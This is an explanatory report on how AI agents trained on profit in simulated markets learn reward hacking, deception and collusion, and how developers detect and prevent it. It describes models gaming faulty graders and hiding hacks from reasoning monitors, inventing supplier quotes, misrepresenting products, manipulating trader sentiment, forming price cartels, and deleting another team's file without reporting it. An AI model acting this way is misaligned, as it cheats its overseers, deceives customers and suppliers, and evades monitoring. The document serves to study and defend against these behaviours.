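Training can turn a rare exploit into the agent's main behavior. If one rollout in a group of eight happens to return a case of beans and collects two refunds, it may have the highest profit in the group. The update then makes returns more likely, so more rollouts include them, until the agent does little else. But the agent has to stumble on the flaw first. Tran and Yu's pricing agents missed a profitable price war because they almost never tried one, and an agent that explores as little would miss many bugs.

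More capable models may rely less on luck to find exploits. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A shopkeeping agent of this kind could work out that its score depends on the cash balance and test which transactions increase that balance. Fixing the refund bug would stop a simpler agent that had only learned to exploit that bug, but a reward-seeking agent would look for another.

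### Simulated people who are too agreeable

A programmer can fix a refund bug by changing a few lines of code, but can't fix a gullible customer played by a language model that way, because no particular line makes it gullible. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) lists two common faults of such simulated users: they agree with the agent's mistakes, and they stick to their assigned personality more consistently than people do. An agent in training can exploit both faults and learn to win the simulated user's approval without completing the task.

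*LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an agent to handle requests in simulated businesses such as shops and airlines, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The experiment varied the customer's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies from one run to the next. At a temperature of 0.1, the customer was highly predictable. The agent's training reward rose faster and ended higher than at 1.0, but its performance on a separate customer-service benchmark got worse, which did not happen with the more varied customer.

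*LOGIGEN* bases its reward on whether the business's database ends up in the right state, not on the simulated customer's opinion. An agent could still exploit a predictable customer by learning phrases that get it to give extra hints. In a simulated shop, the equivalent might be a sentence that makes every customer reveal the most they would pay. The simulator would correctly record the sale and the profit, but few real customers would reveal that.

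### Cheating that training taught

Most experiments on reward hacking during training use programming tasks, because a developer can check whether a program really works. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 1,461 programming problems, using 500 steps of GRPO. The reward came mainly from a test program with known flaws. For example, a submission could make the test program quit early and report success, or return an object that counts as equal to any correct answer.

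A second, stricter grader without those holes also scored the submissions, but its scores did not affect training. This check works like the repair test. The researchers counted a submission as a hack if it contained a known trick, passed the faulty grader and failed the strict one.

The experiment follows one that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025, which found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to cheat using what it already knows about its tests. Hu and colleagues supplied that knowledge either in the instructions or through earlier training on documents about the test software. All four models learned to cheat in both cases. When the instructions described the tricks, the pass rate on the faulty grader rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

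Cheating then spread to other models without any training. After seeing three passing submissions from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% of its own submissions, and after seeing ten it cheated in 84.9%. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. If a company's agents share code or notes, an exploit could therefore spread from one agent to the rest.

Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that a model can learn to hack when 1% of the examples it imitates are hacks, and that later reinforcement learning amplifies the behaviour and spreads it to other kinds of task. Developers risk the same problem when they collect the most successful rollouts from a simulator and train a model to copy them. If the simulator has a refund bug, the collection will probably include rollouts that exploited it.

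Teaching a model good values first doesn't solve the problem either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes giving gpt-oss-20b "character training" in a written set of values, then training it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that it could cheat on. The model still learned to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to keep reward hacking from leading to broader misbehaviour by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model still misbehaved more broadly after it learned to hack. The researchers also trained control models in a copy of the environment with the loopholes removed, which extends the repair test to a whole training run.

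None of these tasks was a market, and the models had unusually easy ways to cheat. The closest business evidence comes from *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Uber built a simulated customer-support desk. They report that when the reward depended only on the outcome, the agent had misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the episodes that earned a positive reward. It made something up in about 3.8% of all episodes. Some of this could be harmful conduct that would also work on real customers, rather than simulator exploitation, since they too might believe a false statement about company policy.

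### Gaming live users

Models can also game feedback from real users. Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, partly on how people respond to it, and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways the model gamed this feedback.

Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file, and its training software originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Sergio Paniego's watercolour project had good reason to discard attempts that timed out, but discarding attempts is risky when the agent can cause the error itself. A trading agent whose crashed sessions were discarded could learn to crash them whenever it was losing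 money.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Asking a question is often the right thing to do, so reading a single conversation might not have revealed the problem.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking but also makes it harder to hide. In a simulator, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users complain or stop using the product. This protection depends on users noticing, and on somebody tracking measures outside the reward, such as the number of edits.

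### How often finished models cheat

Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and that the scenarios cover 11 environments with five repeats of each variant.

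In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Deleting the file would free up the same space in a real company, so this is harmful conduct, not an exploit of the simulator. A model could avoid every such shortcut and still learn to collect double refunds, because the trades that produce them may look legitimate.

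These tests used finished models, so they also can't show what a model would learn from further training in a faulty market. The direction of the results is at least encouraging for developers choosing a starting model. But in the grid puzzles of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models earned high visible rewards while doing badly on hidden safety goals, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this.

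### Checking the books instead of the agent's story

Isolating the sandbox keeps an agent from tampering with the computer that runs the simulator, but the agent can still exploit flaws in the simulated market. The most basic defence is to grade what happened and ignore what the agent says happened. Microsoft's *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues), a set of artificial applications that includes a bank and a lodging site, does this by comparing the application's database before and after each run. A language model makes the final comparison with the correct result, but it never sees the agent's account of its work, so an agent can't pass by claiming a booking it didn't make.

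Echoverse ignores changes beyond the ones a task requires, so an agent isn't penalized for something harmless like starring an email. But an agent could also make an unwanted booking alongside the right one and still pass. Arora and colleagues' support desk counts the records at the start and end of each run to catch invented entries, and checks the agent's factual claims against what its tools returned. Their paper doesn't report how much these checks reduce cheating.

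A developer can catch the double-refund bug by comparing two sets of accounts that should agree. If the supplier's account shows a payment of $50 and the shop's shows a receipt of $100, the program has created money. Checking profit against the simulator's hidden books helps little, because profit is already calculated from those books and the bug makes them wrong. Comparing accounts would still miss agents that exploit forgetful customers or gullible suppliers, since the accounts agree in those cases.

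### Other simulators and changing rules

A developer can also test the trained agent in a second simulator that it never practised in. If the two simulators' errors are independent, the policy that seemed to earn 132 will earn about 100 in the second one, which exposes the false gain. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it will still appear to earn 126. Two simulators that share accounting software, or use similar language models as customers, may therefore give similar results that are both wrong. The developer also has to avoid using scores in the second simulator to choose between many agents, since that would favour agents that exploit its flaws too.

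*MIMESIS* (2026) uses this kind of test. It trained a model with 9 billion weights to imitate users, drawing on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. It then trained agents across eight environments, with either this model or the much more general GPT-5.5 playing the user. Agents trained with the specialized model did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 on all nine user models they hadn't encountered in training. This is good evidence that their gains didn't depend on one simulated user's quirks, but all nine users were models and might share a tendency to be too patient or agreeable.

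Training and testing should also use different graders. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes using different language models to score the conversations in each, because an agent may learn to produce what a particular model scores highly.

Changing the rules during training makes any one flaw less reliable for the agent to exploit. A developer might vary how suppliers check quotes or how customers respond to refunds, in addition to varying parameters for realism. In the earlier calculation, averaging each policy's profit over four simulators with independent errors would halve the standard deviation to 5, and the best of 1,000 policies would appear to earn 116. But most variations reuse the same program, and if all four simulators share faulty refund code, the agent can exploit it in every one.

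### Reading transcripts and planting flaws

Reviewing the record of what an agent did can also reveal cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search the full records of agents taking cybersecurity tests, including their reasoning. AISI repeatedly refined this monitor and checked it against examples that people had found, but still treats its results as lower bounds because it may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat that its own transcript tool found. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch cheats the tool missed.

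Asking the agent is less reliable. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the British tests took forbidden shortcuts, and when questioned afterward, they described this as wrong less than half the time.

An agent can also leave its cheating out of its reasoning. Hu and colleagues studied this in models that had learned about the test software from documents. The two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks in their reasoning, and Llama and Gemma hid or disguised nearly all of theirs, although nobody had rewarded them for concealment. Penalizing an agent for mentioning a hack could make this worse. Earlier studies cited by Hu and colleagues found that such penalties can teach models to hide their hacks.

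A transcript also shows only what the agent did, and an exploit may consist of ordinary actions in a faulty simulated market. Accepting a refund of 80 cents on the dollar, or selling to a customer who has forgotten last month's stale coffee, can look like normal business. To recognize the exploit, the reader has to know how the market should have responded.

Planting loopholes in a simulator makes it possible to detect exploitation without interpreting the transcript. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable loopholes into computer tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. A market designer could make one obscure supplier pay double refunds and count how often the agent goes back to it. This measures the agent's willingness to use loopholes, but it can't find accidental ones. The reward during training should exclude any money from the planted loophole.

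### Repairing the environment from failed runs

Echoverse uses agents' failures to find mistakes in the environment. When a run fails, other AI agents check whether the task was possible, whether the application worked and whether the grader looked for the right result. They fix any fault before using the remaining failures to decide what the model should practise. They are not allowed to make a task easier just to raise the pass rate.

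On the simulated lodging site, a broken control for the number of guests blocked correct bookings. Repairing it raised the share of affected bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. On a simulated chat site, the grader no longer matched the data, and fixing it raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%.

After two rounds of repairs to the lodging site, a model trained on its tasks succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for a model trained on the earlier version. Both models learned by imitating successful runs from GPT-5.4. The repairs changed the site, its tasks and its grader together, and each model was tested on its own version of the site, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better training from the effect of tasks becoming possible. Separately, reinforcement learning in five of the applications raised the success rate on unseen tasks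 from 58.8% to 68.0%.

Pandya and colleagues also tested their main imitation-trained model on live websites, where it could not rely on the copies' bugs. Its success rate on one benchmark was 71.5%, up from 66.5% before the full training. In a smaller comparison on a live recipe site, one model's success rate fell from 80% to 75% after training on simplified copies, while a model trained on more detailed copies reached 85%. That difference is weak evidence because there were only a few dozen tasks, but a plausible explanation is that habits such as repeating a click that did nothing carried no penalty in the simplified copies.

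The paper describes the inspection only for failed runs, so this method could miss an agent that doubles its money by exploiting refunds. In a simulated market, the developer should inspect the most profitable runs at least as closely as the failed ones, and repeat them in a copy of the simulator with any suspicious rule fixed.

StoreBench's developers do something similar for flaws they already know about. Their catalogue records each exploit, how much an agent gained from it and how they fixed it. An automatic test checks whether any change to the software has brought the flaw back, and a script tries all the known exploits whenever the developers recalibrate the shop. Neither the test nor the script can find an exploit that isn't in the catalogue.

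Repairs also work best before training. Fixing the refund bug afterward changes later rewards, but the agent still tends to return beans until further training changes its weights, and Khalifa and Khan's result suggests that traces of cheating can resurface. It is safer to go back to a version of the model from before it found the bug. In an account of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that it has renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misconduct. It also warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

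## Deception and collusion that profit rewards

An agent can still learn misconduct that would be profitable in a real market, even after the simulator's flaws are repaired. It would learn such misconduct better in a perfectly accurate simulator than in a crude one. The fault would then be in the fifth premise, that what earns profit is what people want done.

### Harm that costs the agent nothing

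Suppose a simulated shop sells headphones with a ten-hour battery and makes $10 on each pair. If the shop states the battery life accurately, 50 of every 100 visitors buy, and if it falsely claims twenty hours, 60 do. The ten extra customers each get headphones worth $15 less to them than they paid.

| Claimed battery life | Shop's profit | Loss to the extra customers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours | $500 | $0 |
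| Twenty hours | $600 | $150 |

An agent trained on profit will learn to tell this lie, even though it costs customers more than it earns the shop. If two rollouts in a GRPO group differ only in this claim, the dishonest one earns $100 more, and the update makes the claim more likely. The customers' $150 loss isn't in the reward, so it has no effect on the weights. The agent can learn this without intending to deceive, as long as it sometimes writes the claim and earns more when it does.

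A real seller may later lose money over some of this harm, through returned goods, lawsuits and lost customers. A simulation includes these losses only if its builder added them.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social-media users, then checked whether the models had become less honest. (Moloch is a god associated with child sacrifice. A 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander used the name for competition that pushes everyone to give up something they value.)

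In the sales task, the model writes a pitch for an electronic product based on its real Amazon description. In the election task, it writes a campaign statement based on a real candidate's biography. In the social-media task, it writes a post about a news article. Each task has 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini simulates an audience of 20 people with different life stories. Each person reads two messages about the same item, writes down what they think of both, and picks one.

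El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two methods, rejection fine-tuning and text feedback. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and the losing message is discarded. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. The comments can include details that a vote can't, such as that shoppers liked the choice of colours but found the opening dull. Both methods reinforce whichever message wins, though neither is GRPO, which El and Zou leave for future work.

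Each trained model then competed against its untrained version, and GPT-4o looked for misleading or harmful content in what both had written. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%, populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
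| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%, populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%, encouraging unsafe behaviour 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%, encouraging unsafe behaviour 1.0% → 1.4% |

Imitation alone gave broadly similar results. Flagged content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social-media posts, which contained less disinformation after training with either method.

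The description of one product, a watch case, didn't mention a material, and neither did the untrained model. After imitation training, the model mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback it said the case was silicone. Some of the other flagged changes are milder. For example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the model trained with text feedback wrote 80. Populism, which here means setting ordinary people against an enemy such as "the radical progressive left", needn't involve a false statement.

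The paper's best-known figures combine results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from training Llama by imitation and the second from training it with text feedback. The matching pairs are 6.3% with 5.7% for imitation, and 5.9% with 14.0% for text feedback. The abstract's election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The sales figures also measure wins between competing pitches rather than actual sales, so a 6.3% increase means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of its contests, where 50% would be a tie.

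### How much of the success came from lying

Misrepresentation by Llama rose 14%, from about 23 of 1,024 pitches to about 27. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. GPT-4o judged the messages three times, which measures its consistency but not what would happen with other products or another round of training. Qwen's social-media posts provide the strongest evidence, as the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49.

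Lies can't explain most of the models' success. Suppose a flagged message always beats an unflagged one. Each extra lie then turns an even contest into a certain win, so

largest gain from lying = ½ × (share flagged after − share flagged before)

For Llama's sales pitches, this is half of 0.32 percentage points, or 0.16 of the 5.93-point gain. For Qwen's social-media posts, it is about 1.6 of the 7.5-point gain. GPT-4o will have missed some lies, and vague exaggeration may have helped, but most of the improvement must come from something else, such as clearer or livelier writing. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by between 40% and 57%, but Qwen won almost no more contests.

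The result also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. After training, the models again won more contests and produced more misrepresentation and populism. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Flagged content increased in 13 of the 20 combinations, compared with 18 in the original experiment.

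People also preferred the sales pitches from the version of Llama trained with text feedback, saying they would be more likely to buy after reading them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to human readers. It is weaker evidence on whether deception increases sales, since few of the pitches were misleading and nobody bought anything. A real buyer could discover that the watch case wasn't silicone and return it, but neither the simulated shoppers nor the human volunteers could. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize invented facts, which would reduce the effect they found.

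In a check against human judgement, the GPT-4o detector found eight of ten misrepresentations but only six of ten posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour. It wrongly flagged none of the ten honest sales pitches, but ten is too few to establish how many of its flags are false. It flags only about 1% of Qwen's pitches, so a false-alarm rate of half a per cent would account for about half of those flags and would rarely show up in a sample of ten.

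### A trader that learned to set the mood

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) studied a form of deception in which the learner doesn't write anything itself. Byrd used reinforcement learning to train a small trading network that controls a language model. About every 30 seconds, the network chooses how many shares to buy or sell and a number between −1 and 1 that sets the mood of a social-media post. A program translates that number into words such as "extremely negative", and a version of Llama 3.2, whose weights never change, writes the post in that mood.

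A second trader checks its feed about once a minute, estimates whether recent posts are positive or negative, and trades accordingly. Both traders' orders go into a replay of real Nasdaq orders for eight companies' shares and one fund. The network's reward is the percentage change in the value of its account, and its training included no instructions about what the posts' mood was for.

The network earned an average of about $803 per session when it could post, 50% more than the $533 it earned when it couldn't. It did better with seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that it learned to use the mood of its posts to push the other trader into trades that benefited it. This resembles a "pump and dump", in which someone talks up a share they own and then sells it. US law treats this as fraud. In an earlier paper, he found that a trading agent could learn another banned practice, spoofing,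 simply because it was the most profitable policy. Spoofing means placing orders that one plans to cancel, to create a false impression of demand.

The evidence that posting caused the extra profit is fairly weak. Profits varied so much that, if the 180 runs of each version are independent, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. Both versions used the same five days of data, so a paired comparison might give a clearer answer. The network also traded in the same hour it had trained on. In an earlier test without the second trader, its average profit fell from over $500 in the training hour to about $20 in a later, unseen period.

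The trader who read the posts lost only about $2.50 more per session, while the network gained $270. The rest of that gain must have come from trading against the recorded orders, which is possible because the deceived trader's orders can shift the price at which the network trades. But the people behind the recorded orders couldn't react to the manipulation, and the deceived trader couldn't learn to ignore the posts. Byrd suggests replacing that trader with one that learns, which would show how much manipulation a reader tolerates before it stops trusting the feed.

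### Cartels and invented quotes

Vending-Bench scores models only on their final bank balance. It tests finished models rather than training them, but it shows a wider range of misconduct than either training experiment. In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another, and each is scored separately.

Andon Labs counts a model's false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule is meant to exclude memory errors, such as misremembering a price.

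Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the test, describes one of these cartels, in a game against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Undercutting the agreed price can be much more profitable than keeping to it. If three machines charging $2.15 share 90 customers equally, each earns $19.50, but a machine charging $2.14 that attracts all 90 earns $57.60.

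Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up the products.

Opus 5 broke truces but still didn't win. In the Arena round of July 24, it finished with about $7,000, behind Sol's $7,400 and ahead of Kimi's $3,200, according to TechFeed. The $11,182 that some press reports give as its result against rivals is its average when it ran a machine alone. On July 25, Anthropic described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That can be consistent with its behaviour in the Arena, since a model may be honest in most situations and still fix prices when it has rivals and a sales target.

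Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list.

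GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of these models without lying at all. The balances below come from runs in which each model had the market to itself:

| Model | Average balance | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied about quotes, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied about quotes, hid duplicate shipments |
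| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented quotes and price histories |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited prices that matched reality |

Andon Labs didn't train any model on these profits. The fake quote for soda shows that the simulator can reward a lie, so training there might reinforce lying. Finding out whether a model would learn to lie, and how quickly, would require a training run.

### Orders to make money, and victims who don't exist

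The instructions may account for some of the misconduct. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that an earlier Claude model lied and cheated after being told to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its balance. Another Arena prompt threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview.

But a demand for profit doesn't necessarily make a model lie. GPT-6 Astra had the same goal and stayed honest, and Opus 5.5 refused to join cartels while it competed for the highest balance. Repeating the runs with an added rule against lying and price-fixing would show how much the instructions matter. They may matter less in training. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* became more deceptive despite instructions to be truthful, and the programming models that Hu and colleagues trained learned forbidden tricks.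 If an agent earns more whenever it breaks a rule, training can teach it to ignore the rule.

A model might also lie because it knows the suppliers and customers aren't real. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. But this doesn't explain every case. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization". The model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

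Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models misbehave if their training rewarded it but avoid thinking of themselves as bad. This explanation fits the talk of stabilization, but testing a finished model can't confirm it, because the test doesn't show which rewards the model was trained on.

Training a model on profits it earned by lying is risky, even if it lied only to simulated suppliers. The update makes lying more likely whether or not the model believed the suppliers were real. The habit is then harmless only while the model can tell simulated suppliers from real ones, and developers who want useful training try to make the two hard to distinguish.

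### Whether honest agents can win

Astra's result shows that an agent can make a great deal of money in Vending-Bench without lying. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 also used clean tactics when it beat Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. When each model ran a machine alone, Opus 4.7 earned more, at $10,937 against GPT-5.5's $7,524.

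Honesty can also coincide with lower profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model and fewer cartels, but the model earned less than earlier versions. Because models differ in many other ways, none of these comparisons can show how much deception affects profit.

Training compares attempts by the same agent, so an honest agent that performs well can still learn to lie if its dishonest attempts earn more. Astra might have finished with $16,000 if it had also invented quotes, and GRPO would then have favoured those runs. In the soda negotiation, though, the second supplier might have agreed to $1.00 without the invented quote. A developer could measure the effect of such a lie by copying a run just before a negotiation and sending two versions of the same email, one with an invented quote and one with a plain request for the same price.

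*Moloch's Bargain* offers better grounds for optimism, because lies can explain so little of the models' success. A developer could run a detector on the winning messages and discard those it flags before training the model to imitate the rest. If the earlier calculation is roughly right, Llama would keep nearly all of its gain in sales. El and Zou propose using detectors during training but haven't tested this, and they warn that no set of detectors will catch every kind of harm.

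### Putting a price on harm

The most direct remedy is to charge the agent for the harm it does:

reward = profit − w × harm to others

With w = 1, the false claim about the headphones scores 600 − 150 = 450, less than the 500 for an honest description. In this example, the honest description scores higher whenever w is above two-thirds.

StoreBench provides some evidence that agents respond to such charges. Its trained agent improved most at shipping and returns, where the reward includes fines and credits. But a faulty charge, like StoreBench's original refund rule, can make it profitable to short-change the customers it was meant to protect.

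Vending-Bench includes unhappy customers who ask for refunds, but TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid out only $8.54 across six Arena games. Andon Labs doesn't list the treatment of earlier customers among the influences on sales in Vending-Bench. A simulator could make refusing refunds more expensive by having customers remember how they were treated, so that a shop that depends on regular customers loses money when it disappoints them, though this wouldn't protect people who buy only once, in the simulator or outside it.

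Agents in the Arena can also complain to a simulated management. According to Сизов, management replied to every report that it might or might not act, and it never did. Sol broke the agreement first, but when Opus 5 matched its price of $2.14, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5. An agent trained in such a market would have no reason to expect a regulator to punish it.

A more realistic regulator would catch some offenders and fine them heavily, but this can fail with GRPO. Suppose the regulator catches one false headphone claim in ten and fines the shop $1,200. The average fine is $120 per lie, more than the $100 the lie earns, so lying loses money. Now take a group with two honest rollouts and two dishonest ones:

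| Liars caught | Chance | Combined advantage of the two liars |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | +2.00 |
| One | 18% | −1.02 |
| Both | 1% | −2.00 |
| Average | | +1.42 |

The agent learns to lie because dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the rare fine, just as it shrank the rare large loss in the losing gamble. Even a million-dollar fine would lower the average only to +1.39. The developer can remove the division, or charge $120 for every lie instead of $1,200 for one in ten. Real regulators can't catch every lie, but a simulator records the true battery life and can check each claim against it.

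Claims written in free text are harder to check, and the developer will probably need a language model to read them. Once that model's verdict affects the reward, the agent has an incentive to find wording that the model misses. If a detector finds only six of ten harmful posts, as GPT-4o did with unsafe encouragement, training against it could simply teach the agent to write more like the four it missed. A second detector that does not affect the reward would help show whether this is happening.

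AI companies can also restrict how their models are trained, independently of the simulator. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election data through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the data. They found no comparable limits on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

Collusion is the hardest of these harms to penalize, because an agent can keep prices high without agreeing to anything. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 refused one invitation in writing, saying it wouldn't "enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A penalty for emails that propose a cartel wouldn't deter that plan and might encourage it. Tran and Yu's audit can detect unspoken collusion by forcing one firm to cut its price and measuring how the other responds. But a developer using the audit in the reward would have to run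 copies of the market throughout training.
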